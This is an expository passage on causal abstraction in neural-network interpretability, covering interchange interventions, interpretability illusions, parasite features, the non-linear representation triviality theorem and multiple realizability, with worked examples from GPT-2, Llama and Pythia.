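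It seems reasonable to state the range of inputs that a claim covers and test the values they produce, but those values can still form an unusual combination. When we swapped only one of the two mixed neurons earlier, both had the value 0.94, a combination that no input produces. That made the swap fail, but an unusual combination can also make a swap succeed for the wrong reason.

### A dormant pathway

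In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give a simple example. A network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units: h1 equals x but has no connection to the output, h2 is always 0, and h3 also equals x. The output is 2h2 + h3.

| Run | h1, h2, h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| x = 5 | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, with h3 from x = 5 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
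| x = 1, with a mixture of h1 and h2 from x = 5 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last row swaps a single direction halfway between h1 and h2, which DAS could learn. The two runs differ by 4 in h1 and not at all in h2. Swapping along the mixed direction raises both units by 2, and since h2 has a weight of 2 in the output, the output rises by 4. From the outputs alone, we might conclude that this direction carries x, although in ordinary runs only h3 does. Makelov and colleagues call h1 causally disconnected, and they call h2 dormant because it could affect the output but normally doesn't vary.

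Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model reads, for example, that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and it should answer "Mary". Earlier work had found that some parts of the network send a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that later parts use it to choose the other name. A block of neurons in layer 8 sits between them but had seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal in this block and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average after the swap.

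| What we swap | Neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| everything | −8% | 124% |
| the learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| only the part of it that affects later steps | 14% | 128% |
| only the rest of it | 0% | 14% |

For the residual stream, "later steps" means the three attention heads that earlier work had identified as choosing the name.

The learned direction in the block of neurons had a large effect, although swapping the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't influence later steps. The test sentences used new names, objects and wording, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

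The direction DAS found in the residual stream passed the same tests, so Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method. They recommend using it at bottlenecks like the residual stream, which all the information at a given position in the text has to pass through, and checking more than the final output.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a good direction can fail the same test. A network's activations vary in many ways that have no effect on later layers, and a direction that carries real information will usually include some of this variation.

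Their example is h3 in the copying network. We can split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on 2h2 + h3, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. If we swap only the second part from x = 5 into x = 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore seems to reject the direction that really carries x.

This result depends on the length of the remaining part. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before swapping, and Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the drop larger. In this network, rescaling removes the drop. The hidden units become 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 5. But the suspicious mixture of h1 and h2 gives the same values after rescaling, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the output. Without rescaling, the mixture gives an output of 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the good direction's output of 1.8. The test therefore can't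 identify the bad direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues also object that swapping the direction in layer 8 changed GPT-2's answer only 4% of the time, which they count as a failure to find anything. They point out that a swap can remove half of a preference without changing the answer, for example by lowering the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three with an effect this large would together change the answer.

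Another experiment tried to change facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, by training a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained and tested on one pair supports only a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer.

They are right that a direction can be sound even if later steps ignore part of it. In their search, they also found the name signal in the residual stream after layer 8, with an IIA of about 70%, and hardly at all in the neurons. But the result with random weights is harder to dismiss, because if we can find such a direction whatever the weights are, finding one isn't evidence of what the network learned.

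Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we rotate the copying network's hidden units, the suspicious mixture can take over the role of h3. To call it an illusion, we need a reason to prefer the original units, which is the earlier problem of choosing variables for the hardware. For language models, they argue that attention heads and blocks of neurons do different kinds of work, so we shouldn't mix them freely.

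### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that swaps often produce unnatural states. Suppose a network's ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that the same thing eventually happens with almost any shape, except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also measured three common methods, including Boundless DAS, and found that all three moved states away from the natural distribution.

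This departure can be harmless if it doesn't affect later steps. In the equality network, changing H1 and H2 from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) produces a setting that no binary input can produce, but the next layer uses only their sum, so nothing after them changes. The departure is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, like the one through h2, or changes behavior in a way our test doesn't detect.

Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. The change to (0.5, 0.5) doesn't matter if we claim that these units together carry the result for the first pair, but it does if we want to know how much H1 alone contributes to K1, because that contribution has halved.

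One proposal for reducing this risk adds a penalty to the training of alignment maps to keep the altered states closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. On small artificial tasks, a version that targets only the relevant directions also helped swaps work on unfamiliar inputs. The method is intended as an initial step, and it helps less when a swap puts the network into a natural state that belongs to a different kind of input.

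### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (2026) starts with a language model that correctly matches verbs to subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", and adds one neuron. The neuron's activation is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

We look for a feature that makes feminine subjects take plural verbs. Suppose the model chooses a plural verb when a quantity representing grammatical number is above 0, and this quantity is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman". We swap along a direction halfway between the gender neuron and the number quantity.

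| Run | Gender neuron | Number quantity | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| the man | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| the woman | +1 | −0.5 | is |
| the man, with the mixed direction from the woman | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The swap has the effect we were looking for, even though the model never uses gender to choose a verb's number. It works by connecting a discriminative direction, which separates two kinds of input, to a steering direction, which changes the output. If the two directions are causally unrelated in the model, the paper calls the result a parasite feature.

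Makelov and colleagues describe a special case of this. In a parasite feature, the steering direction can be one the model uses all the time, and the discriminative direction can have a real use elsewhere in the network. The earlier circuit with the idle comparison D1 has a similar structure, since its translation uses D1 to track information and D2 to change the answer.

The paper proves that such features exist under fairly mild conditions. Along the discriminative direction, all states of one class must lie above $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ and all states of the other below $-\delta_{\text{disc}}$. Along the steering direction, the output must go one way above $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ and the other way below $-\delta_{\text{steer}}$. If the two directions aren't parallel, a linear map can connect them whenever

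$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}$$

$\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the furthest that any ordinary state lies from 0 along the steering direction, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the shortest distance from an ordinary state to a steering threshold. $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference between two states of the same class along the discriminative direction.

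The map turns a difference along the discriminative direction into a movement m times as large along the steering direction. A swap between classes must move the state past the threshold, which it does if $m \times 2\delta_{\text{disc}}$ is at least $\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}$. Because a swap within a class must never cross a threshold, $m \times \varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ must also be less than $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. The inequality guarantees that some m satisfies both conditions. For example, if $\delta_{\text{disc}} = 1$, $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}} = 0.1$, $\varepsilon_{\max} = 0.5$, $\delta_{\text{steer}} = 2$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}} = 1.5$, they hold for $1.25 \le m < 15$.

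None of these conditions requires the network to use the two directions together. The proof assumes that the network gives the algorithm's answers without any intervention, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing. A similar theorem covers rotations, but its conditions are stricter because a rotation can't amplify a difference. The classes must be far enough apart that $\delta_{\text{disc}} > \varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}$, and states within a class must be close together along both directions.

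### Parasites in real language models

The researchers then trained DAS to find the gender rule in ordinary language models, with no added neuron. They used rotations and slightly more flexible maps, which also stretch two of the rotated quantities. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap with a flexible map made the verb form the rule predicts about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did as well as the flexible maps, at about 12 times, so using only rotations may not prevent the problem.

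This experiment tests only how a swap changes the output. A researcher who also checked runs without an intervention would reject the gender rule as a full abstraction of these models, because on those runs the models don't give a singular feminine subject a plural verb.

Carry, the variable from the benchmark's addition task, is the more worrying case because Llama-3.1 8B does add correctly. Rotations had failed to isolate it, but swaps of Carry worked well at layer 20 with the flexible map.

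Two findings suggest that this is a parasite. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama has usually computed the sum by the end of layer 18, so a separate carry at layer 20 would probably serve no purpose. *Parasite Features* reports that the same kind of map could use the difference between sums that carry and sums that don't to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9. Each of these nine nonsense rules worked at least 96.6% of the time.

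### Checking a successful swap

The most direct check is ablation, which removes the feature and tests whether the network still works. When the researchers removed the two directions found using the map, Llama's accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random pairs of directions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points. The drop for the learned directions is slightly larger than that variation, but almost half of all pairs of final digits require a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if Llama relied on those directions for the carry.

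When we remove part of a network, other components can take over its role. An ablation with little effect is therefore strong evidence that the feature isn't needed, but it doesn't prove that the network normally doesn't use it. A large effect doesn't prove that the network normally does use it, since the removal might have put the network into an unnatural state. Ablation can't help with the gender rule because the models don't follow that rule.

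The researchers also studied the geometry of the directions by moving random prompts to different points in the plane that the flexible map had found and recording how the output changed. For both the gender rule and Carry, one diagonal separated the two classes of input, and moving along the other changed the output. When they did the same for ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

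For Carry, moving a prompt into one region added 10 to the answer and moving it into the other subtracted 10, apparently whether or not the original sum carried. A real carry variable has only two values, so changing it could subtract 10 from a sum that carries or add 10 to one that doesn't, but could never add another 10 to a sum that already carries.

A right angle between the directions is only a sign that they are unrelated. *Parasite Features* gives no formal definition of causal independence, and it allows that unrelated directions might not be perpendicular. Directions that influence each other may also be unrelated in practice if the network corrects for that influence. So we still need to know something about the task, such as that the form of an English verb doesn't depend on the subject's gender.

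Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing the effect of swapping a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place. The whole swap requires no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the copying network, where this is exact, the suspicious mixture of h1 and h2 adds 4 to the output, the direction perpendicular to it in the same two units subtracts 4, and h3 adds 4, so the whole swap adds 4. If a part has a larger effect than the whole, the combined effect of the other parts must be in the opposite direction.

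On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as a swap of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to its usual training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, its effect on the state just before the output fell close to that target across fourteen models.

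The comparison exposes the direction in GPT-2's layer 8, where swapping the part removed 47% of the preference and swapping the whole state removed none. But it misses the direction in the copying network, where both swaps add 4. It also doesn't apply directly to Carry, because swapping the whole state can replace the entire answer, not just its tens digit.

Finally, we can test hypotheses that we know are false. If the same method finds a variable that adds 7 whenever a sum carries, its success in finding one that adds 10 is weak evidence. In another such test, researchers trained a map to make Llama judge a review as positive if it was about entertainment and negative if it was about food. On words not used in training, swaps between the two topics made the target label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label.

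This kind of control depends on which false hypotheses we choose. A false hypothesis may fail because the network happens to lack a suitable steering direction, even though a parasite exists for the hypothesis we care about. And even if many false hypotheses succeed, the sensible one could still be true. *Parasite Features* allows that Llama might store a carry in some non-linear form, but finding it would take an even more flexible map, which could also find more parasites.

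## Does every network implement every algorithm?

The spurious carry in Llama came from a linear map with very little freedom. In July 2025, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proved that if the map is unrestricted, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task.

### The theorem

The proof needs five assumptions:

- We could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
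- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different hidden states (the lists of activations in a layer).
- Every output is reachable from every layer, which means that some hidden state there would make the network give it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

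If all five hold, then for any algorithm that solves the task, we can translate each hidden layer so that every interchange intervention on the network gives the same output as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. This includes interventions on several variables at once and interventions that reuse values from earlier ones. The translation leaves the inputs unchanged and takes the network's most probable answer as its output.

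The result depends mostly on the second assumption, that the network loses no information. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies it, if we ignore rounding. Other networks lose information. For example, no map can recover A1 from the first layer of the small equality network.

### Relabelling the hidden states

Suppose a network solves the equality task on binary inputs without any separate comparisons. It has one hidden layer of three units, and each of the sixteen inputs gives a different hidden state. We want to show that this network implements the equality circuit.

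We first replace the three units with three new variables, each identifying the whole input. On input 1, 1, 0, 1, all three have the value 1101. We get B1 by checking whether the first two digits of the first variable match, and B2 by checking whether the last two digits of the second variable match. We don't use the third variable.

| Run | New variables | B1, B2 | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
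| first input | 1101, 1101, 1101 | 1, 0 | the one the input produces | 0 |
| second input | 0111, 0111, 0111 | 0, 1 | the one the input produces | 0 |
| first input, with B1 from the second | 0111, 1101, 1101 | 0, 0 | our choice | 1 |

No input produces the combination in the last row, so we can choose which hidden state it describes. The circuit requires C = 1 here, so we pick an unused hidden state that makes the network output 1. The three variables have 16^3 = 4,096 combinations, and inputs produce only 16 of them, so we make 4,080 such choices. Every swap then gives the right output because we chose the hidden states to produce it.

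The general proof works the same way. It starts with a translation $\phi$ in which each new variable differs whenever the hidden states differ:

$$h \neq h' \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i(h) \neq \phi_i(h') \quad \text{for every variable } i$$

The inputs are countable, so the combinations that swaps produce are countable too. If one hidden state gives a particular output by a clear margin, so do all the states close enough to it, and there are uncountably many of these. We therefore never run out of unused states. The leftover variable records the original input and any earlier interventions, which later steps of the algorithm may need.

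A real computer stores activations with limited precision, so the proof doesn't apply to it exactly. This limitation matters little, because even a single 32-bit number can distinguish about four billion inputs.

As with the sixteen-line lookup table, we have to compare A1 with A2 ourselves, because the network never does.

### Putnam's rock again

Putnam could label the rock's states as he liked because the rock was never in exactly the same state twice. The theorem similarly relies on hidden states being distinct. Sutter and colleagues don't discuss Putnam, but Geiger and colleagues make the connection and regard the theorem as a stronger triviality result than the earlier ones.

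The theorem is stronger than Putnam's argument because it meets the conditions that Chalmers added to block that argument. Putnam's labels cover one stretch of a rock's history, while the theorem covers every input and every swap. It also gives each variable of the algorithm its own component of the redescribed system. Chalmers thought a wall had no chance of getting 10^1000 transitions right, but here the map ensures that the transitions are right. He also suggested that each component occupy its own physical region. This requirement would still block the construction, since each new variable depends on every unit in the layer, but it would also exclude the two mixed neurons, where P and Q each depend on both neurons.

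The theorem is narrower than Searle's claim about his wall, because it applies only to networks that already give the algorithm's outputs. A network that sorts lists doesn't implement an algorithm for addition. The theorem also doesn't cover internal settings that no input or swap produces.

Even so, the result is bad for the causal account. Suppose a network is large enough, loses no information and can reach every output from every layer. If we allow every map, the network implements any algorithm that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The requirement about interventions was supposed to add something to input-output equivalence, but for these networks it adds nothing.

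### What trained maps can find

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but a researcher still has to find it. Sutter and colleagues repeated the earlier DAS experiment on the equality task with three kinds of map. With the identity map, they left the neurons as they were and searched for the best groups. The linear map is the usual kind in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which is one-to-one by design and becomes more flexible with more layers.

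The network had three hidden layers of 16 units and answered over 99% of questions correctly. The identity map generally gave the lowest IIA. With linear maps, the IIA for B1 and B2 fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. With the non-linear map, it was close to 100% in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network makes its comparisons.

The algorithm that keeps only the identity of the first object still scored about 50% with all three maps, which seems to contradict the theorem. The researchers checked whether the network had lost the information. In 1,280,000 random inputs, they found no two with the same hidden state. But training had pushed some hidden states very close together, as the smallest distances between them show:

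| | Inputs with the same B1 and B2 | Inputs that differ in B1 or B2 |
|---|---|---|
| input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

The identity of the first object is still there, but only a very fine-grained map can pick it out. When the researchers trained the map on only 1,000 swaps, it fitted over 99% of them. When they trained it on 1,280,000, it never fitted more than 55% of them. They conclude that the map was too small to represent the complicated function in the proof. This seems right, and it means limits on a map's size can exclude some algorithms in practice.

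They don't exclude enough, though. On a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% for B1 and B2.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model names the person who receives something, as GPT-2 small did in the earlier example. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. The researchers tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, the IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the map could still align the algorithm with them after training, though somewhat less accurately than before.

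These networks can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last assumption. The algorithm also isn't strictly an abstraction of them under any map, because they give wrong answers when nobody intervenes. IIA doesn't reflect these errors because it scores only runs with a swap. A perfect IIA can therefore come entirely from the map, which in effect has learned to do the task itself.

In another experiment, each input was three pairs of objects, and the correct output was yes if the objects matched in the middle pair and in at least one other pair. Algorithm 1 checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two pairs both match, then answers yes if either is true. Algorithm 2 checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does, then answers yes if both are true. The researchers trained one network to use Algorithm 1 and another to use Algorithm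 2, so they knew which algorithm each network used when they tested both networks for both algorithms.

| Network | Algorithm 1, linear map | Algorithm 2, linear map | Both, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained to use algorithm 1 | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference |
| trained to use algorithm 2 | about 65% | about 100% | about 100% |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times. The non-linear map made the wrong one look just as good.

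### Several algorithms in one network

Researchers had noticed before the theorem that a network might implement more than one algorithm. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many algorithms can align with one network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the same two causal models can have more than one alignment map between them.

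It is harmless for a network to implement several algorithms when they describe the same process in more or less detail. For example, the small equality network implements the equality circuit, a version that computes only B1 before the final step, and the model with just an input and an output.

The two algorithms for three pairs differ because each has intermediate results that the other lacks. If a layer kept only the two results of algorithm 1, no map could recover algorithm 2 from it. When both results are 0, either the middle pair doesn't match or both outer pairs don't, and we couldn't determine which from the layer. Real networks usually keep much more information than they use, and a flexible map can construct a rival algorithm from the unused information.

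### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which stops the proof from working. There is also a good reason to treat linear maps differently in neural networks: a layer typically starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can directly use any information that a weighted sum can extract. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's IIA rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

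The main objection is that networks may not store everything linearly. The small recurrent networks that stored symbols by size are a clear example of non-linear storage. The evidence is less clear for large language models. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a non-linear form, but *Parasite Features* cites growing evidence that neural networks encode relevant information non-linearly.

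Part of this disagreement is about what "linear" means. Researchers have found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Although this sounds non-linear, it doesn't require a non-linear map, because a circle lies in a plane and a linear map can swap both of the plane's directions together. Storage by size is a better reason to use a non-linear map, because the same direction can then hold several symbols at once.

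A linear limit also depends on which variables we start with. If we modeled a chip using the logarithm of each voltage instead of the voltage itself, different maps would count as linear. And the limit isn't strict enough, since even rotations can find parasite features. It is a sensible default for neural networks, where activations are the natural starting point, but it would be odd to make it part of the definition of implementation for every physical system.

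### Fixing the groups first

Linearity may not be the property that matters. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start with low-level variables already divided into blocks, one for each high-level variable. They ask which changes of variables preserve every constructive abstraction built on those blocks.

They prove that a change is safe exactly when it redescribes each block separately and then, at most, moves the variables to new positions. Within a block, the redescription can be as non-linear as we like, provided it is one-to-one. The danger lies in mixing blocks. Their example starts with two binary variables, X1 and X2, and replaces them with

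$$Y_1 = X_1 \;\mathrm{XOR}\; X_2, \qquad Y_2 = X_2$$

Setting X1 to 0 now means copying the current value of Y2 into Y1, which isn't a hard intervention. We also need both Y1 and Y2 to recover X1. The redescription that turned the circuit with the idle comparison into the equality circuit was of this kind. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof is an extreme case, because each new variable depends on the whole layer.

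Banning all mixing would rule out the rotation that separated P and Q in the two mixed neurons, because that rotation also combines different neurons. Mixing can also be harmless. Suppose one block contains X1 and X2, and the high-level variable is X1 XOR X2. If we XOR a variable from another block into both X1 and X2, the two changes cancel and the high-level variable stays the same. By the theorem, each unsafe change breaks at least one abstraction, but not necessarily all of them.

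The result becomes useful if we can find the blocks before choosing an algorithm. Some statistical methods can do this under certain assumptions about how the data arose. They recover each block as a whole but leave its internal description and the order of the blocks undetermined. Zaghw and colleagues' theorem implies that this ambiguity is harmless. In a small artificial experiment, they trained separate models on the same kind of data and transferred interventions on blocks from one model to another. The interventions had roughly the intended effects.

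This is a more principled reply to the triviality result than banning non-linear maps, because the search for an algorithm can no longer influence the choice of blocks. But someone has to show that the statistical assumptions hold for the network in question, and the network may not compute with the blocks that generated the data.

### Paying for complexity

We could instead allow any map but trust a result less if the map is complicated. The Pythia experiments give this idea some support. The largest model starts to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps, and the map needed to find the algorithm becomes simpler as training continues.

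| Map | IIA for the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| linear | close to 100% only once training is complete |
| non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | reaches 100% as training advances |
| non-linear, 4 layers | high almost throughout, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| non-linear, 8 layers | close to 100% throughout, even before training |

The size of the smallest map that works is some evidence of what the model has learned, but the score of an eight-layer map is not. There is therefore reason to report a range of maps, along with their scores on an untrained copy of the network.

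It is hard to decide how much an extra layer must improve accuracy to justify adding it. Researchers faced the same question with probes, small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable itself. Researchers proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorize, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring how much information it takes to describe the probe. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved and advise researchers to decide case by case.

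A penalty for complexity also wouldn't exclude every doubtful case. The map that turns the circuit with the idle comparison into the equality circuit adds just one comparison, so it is about as simple as a non-linear map can be.

### Testing the map on new inputs

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting. It assigns a hidden state to each combination individually, so it gives no guidance about inputs we left out. We might therefore accept a map only if it also works on new inputs.

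The test for this has to use a different kind of input from those used to fit the map, not just new examples of the same kind. The map that scored over 80% on the untrained equality network did so on held-out inputs, and so did the maps that found the wrong algorithm in the networks for three pairs.

Sutter and colleagues ran such a test on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, training the map on one set of names and testing it on a completely different set. Even complex maps now failed on the model with random weights. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well. The earlier success on the random-weight model therefore seems to have depended on testing the map with names it had been trained on.

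This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to use non-linear maps. But failing the test isn't conclusive, because training the map can go wrong. The researchers repeated their original experiment, with overlapping names, on five versions of the model trained from different random initial weights. One version learned the task, but they couldn't find a good alignment in it and suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough.

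Some evidence suggests that maps which generalize are useful for prediction. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, who found an algorithm's variables in language models and used them to predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, the price question from the Alpaca study might switch to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they applied the algorithm they already used to the new question. The study used only linear maps, so it supports claims of implementation that rest on those, but it didn't test whether non-linear maps would predict behavior as well.

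For some systems, there are no new inputs to try. A circuit with four binary inputs has sixteen possible input combinations, and a map can cover them all. We therefore can't use generalization to decide whether a lookup table for those sixteen combinations implements the equality circuit.

### Accepting the result

Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, are inclined to accept abstraction-under-translation as an analysis of implementation even if we allow every map. They do discuss adding further conditions, such as requiring that the system's parts be natural in some deeper sense or that its states represent the right things.

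On the interventionist view of explanation that they adopt, what matters is whether we can control the system, and the theorem guarantees that we can. For any algorithm that solves the task, the proof shows how to construct a set of operations on the network that makes it respond as the algorithm would. The operations are also modular, so we can change one variable and leave the others alone.

Geiger and colleagues compare the triviality theorem with a family of results called internal model principles, which date back at least to a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. According to these results, an agent that behaves successfully in certain ways must have a corresponding internal structure. Researchers usually present this as good news, because it lets us infer structure from behavior. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we could view the triviality theorem similarly.

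They add that the required operations are very hard to find and that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. This is true of the algorithm that keeps the first object, but in most of the other experiments, reversible networks learned suitable operations well enough to score close to 100%.

To set B1 in the relabelled network, we have to read the whole hidden state, work out which input it came from, compute the answer we want, and put the network into a state that gives that answer. We could control any device this way if it had a state for each answer. This does give us control of the network, but most of the computing happens outside it, so it seems wrong to credit the network with the algorithm.

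Geiger and colleagues would reply, as they do about the circuit with the idle comparison, that this intuition is about good explanation, and that a good explanation should also help us predict new cases and the effects of further training. Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces. If we think the child uses the equality algorithm, we expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. That prediction is reasonable only if the child has a general way of judging sameness that also works for arrows, and an arbitrary map gives us no reason to think the child has one. The right limit on maps may therefore depend on the system, the task and what we want to predict.

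This works well for Chalmers's claim that computation explains behavior, because what counts as a good explanation can depend on our interests. It doesn't help with his other claim, that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind, since whether something has a mind presumably doesn't depend on what we want to predict. If we allow every map, any two networks that behave alike and satisfy the theorem's other assumptions implement the same algorithms. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's second claim must then either limit the maps for reasons independent of our interests or agree that, for such networks, behavior alone is enough for a mind. Block's conversation machine was meant to refute the view that behavior is enough.

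## Can different materials implement the same computation?

If the right computation is enough for a mind, it shouldn't matter whether neurons or silicon carry it out. Philosophers call a property or process multiply realizable if it can occur in physically different systems. On the causal account, a computation is multiply realizable if one high-level model is an abstraction of two different low-level models, with a separate map from each.

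### The equality circuit in relays

A relay is a switch with an electromagnet. Current in its coil pulls a metal arm from one contact to another, and a spring pulls the arm back when the current stops. To compare A1 with A2, we can wire relays 1 and 2 like the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase, so that current reaches the coil of a fifth relay only if both arms are in the same position. Relays 3 and 4 feed a sixth relay in the same way, and relays 5 and 6 light a lamp if their arms are in the same position.

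The table compares this device with the small equality network. V1 to V6 are the voltages across the six coils.

| Circuit variable | Relays | Map | Network | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to A4 | V1 to V4 | 1 if 18 volts or more, 0 if 3 or less | X1 to X4 | same value |
| B1 | V5 | same as above | H1 and H2 | 1 if equal, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | V6 | same as above | H3 and H4 | 1 if equal, otherwise 0 |
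| C | lamp | 1 if lit, otherwise 0 | Y | 1 if 0 or less, otherwise 0 |
| none | positions of the arms | | K1 to K4 | |

Between 3 and 18 volts, an arm's position can depend on where it was before, so the map leaves those voltages out.

Suppose the input is 1, 1, 0, 1 and we set B1 to 0. In the relay device, we do this by holding V5 at 0 volts. The fifth arm springs back to the same position as the sixth, and the lamp lights, which translates to C = 1. The earlier swap of H1 and H2 gives the same result in the network.

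In general, let $\mathcal{R}$ be the relay model, $\mathcal{N}$ the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the equality circuit. If intervention $i$ on the relays and intervention $j$ on the network translate to the same intervention $k$ on the circuit, then

$$\tau_R(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{R}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_k) = \tau_N(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{N}_j))$$

We don't need a direct map between relays and units, and the two maps have little in common. For example, when the first pair matches, a coil is live in the relay device and two units are silent in the other.

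Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, uses examples from Gualtiero Piccinini to distinguish multiple realizability from medium independence. A mousetrap is multiply realizable because it can use a spring, a laser that triggers a falling cage, or a hole under a piece of fabric, but it always needs a mouse. A device that raises one number to the power of another is also medium independent, because the material that carries the numbers can vary too.

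Causal abstraction can't draw this distinction. The mousetrap's causal model includes the values "free" and "caught" but not what is free or caught, so a bird trap could implement it too. Anyone who thinks that only medium-independent systems compute needs a further condition, which is hard to find. Corey Maley objects that if a system only has to be sensitive to certain dimensions of variation, a cylinder lock qualifies, because it responds only to the key's shape.

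### The same at which level?

The relays and the network both implement the equality circuit, but they don't both implement every algorithm for the task. A more detailed algorithm replaces B1 with two variables, G1 and G2. G1 is 1 if A1 is 1 and A2 is 0, and G2 is 1 if A1 is 0 and A2 is 1. G3 and G4 are defined the same way for the second pair. C is 1 if both pairs have a G variable that is 1, or if neither pair does.

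The network implements this algorithm, with each G variable matched to one of the units H1 to H4. The match holds for all sixteen combinations of 0s and 1s in those units. The relay device doesn't implement the algorithm, at least if we describe the device by its voltages and arms. V5 is 0 whichever of the two inputs is larger, and no earlier part of the device combines A1 with A2.

| High-level model | Relays | Network | Device that adds all four inputs in one step |
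|---|---|---|---|
| input and output only | yes | yes | yes |
| with B1 and B2 | yes | yes | no |
| with G1 to G4 | no | yes | no |

So the claim that two systems run the same computation is incomplete until we say which model we mean. Every device that gives the right answers shares the two-variable model, so we can't learn how the devices work from their agreement at that level. Fuentes would fix the level by choosing a set of basic components, such as logic gates. Two computing mechanisms are then of the same type if they have the same components organized in the same way. This works well for digital hardware, but we have no given list of basic components for a trained network or a brain.

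### Which cause should we cite?

Suppose the lamp is dark because the first pair matches and the second doesn't. We could cite B1 = 1 as part of the cause, or say that V5 was 23.7 volts. Both are true, but the exact voltage includes detail that makes no difference to the lamp.

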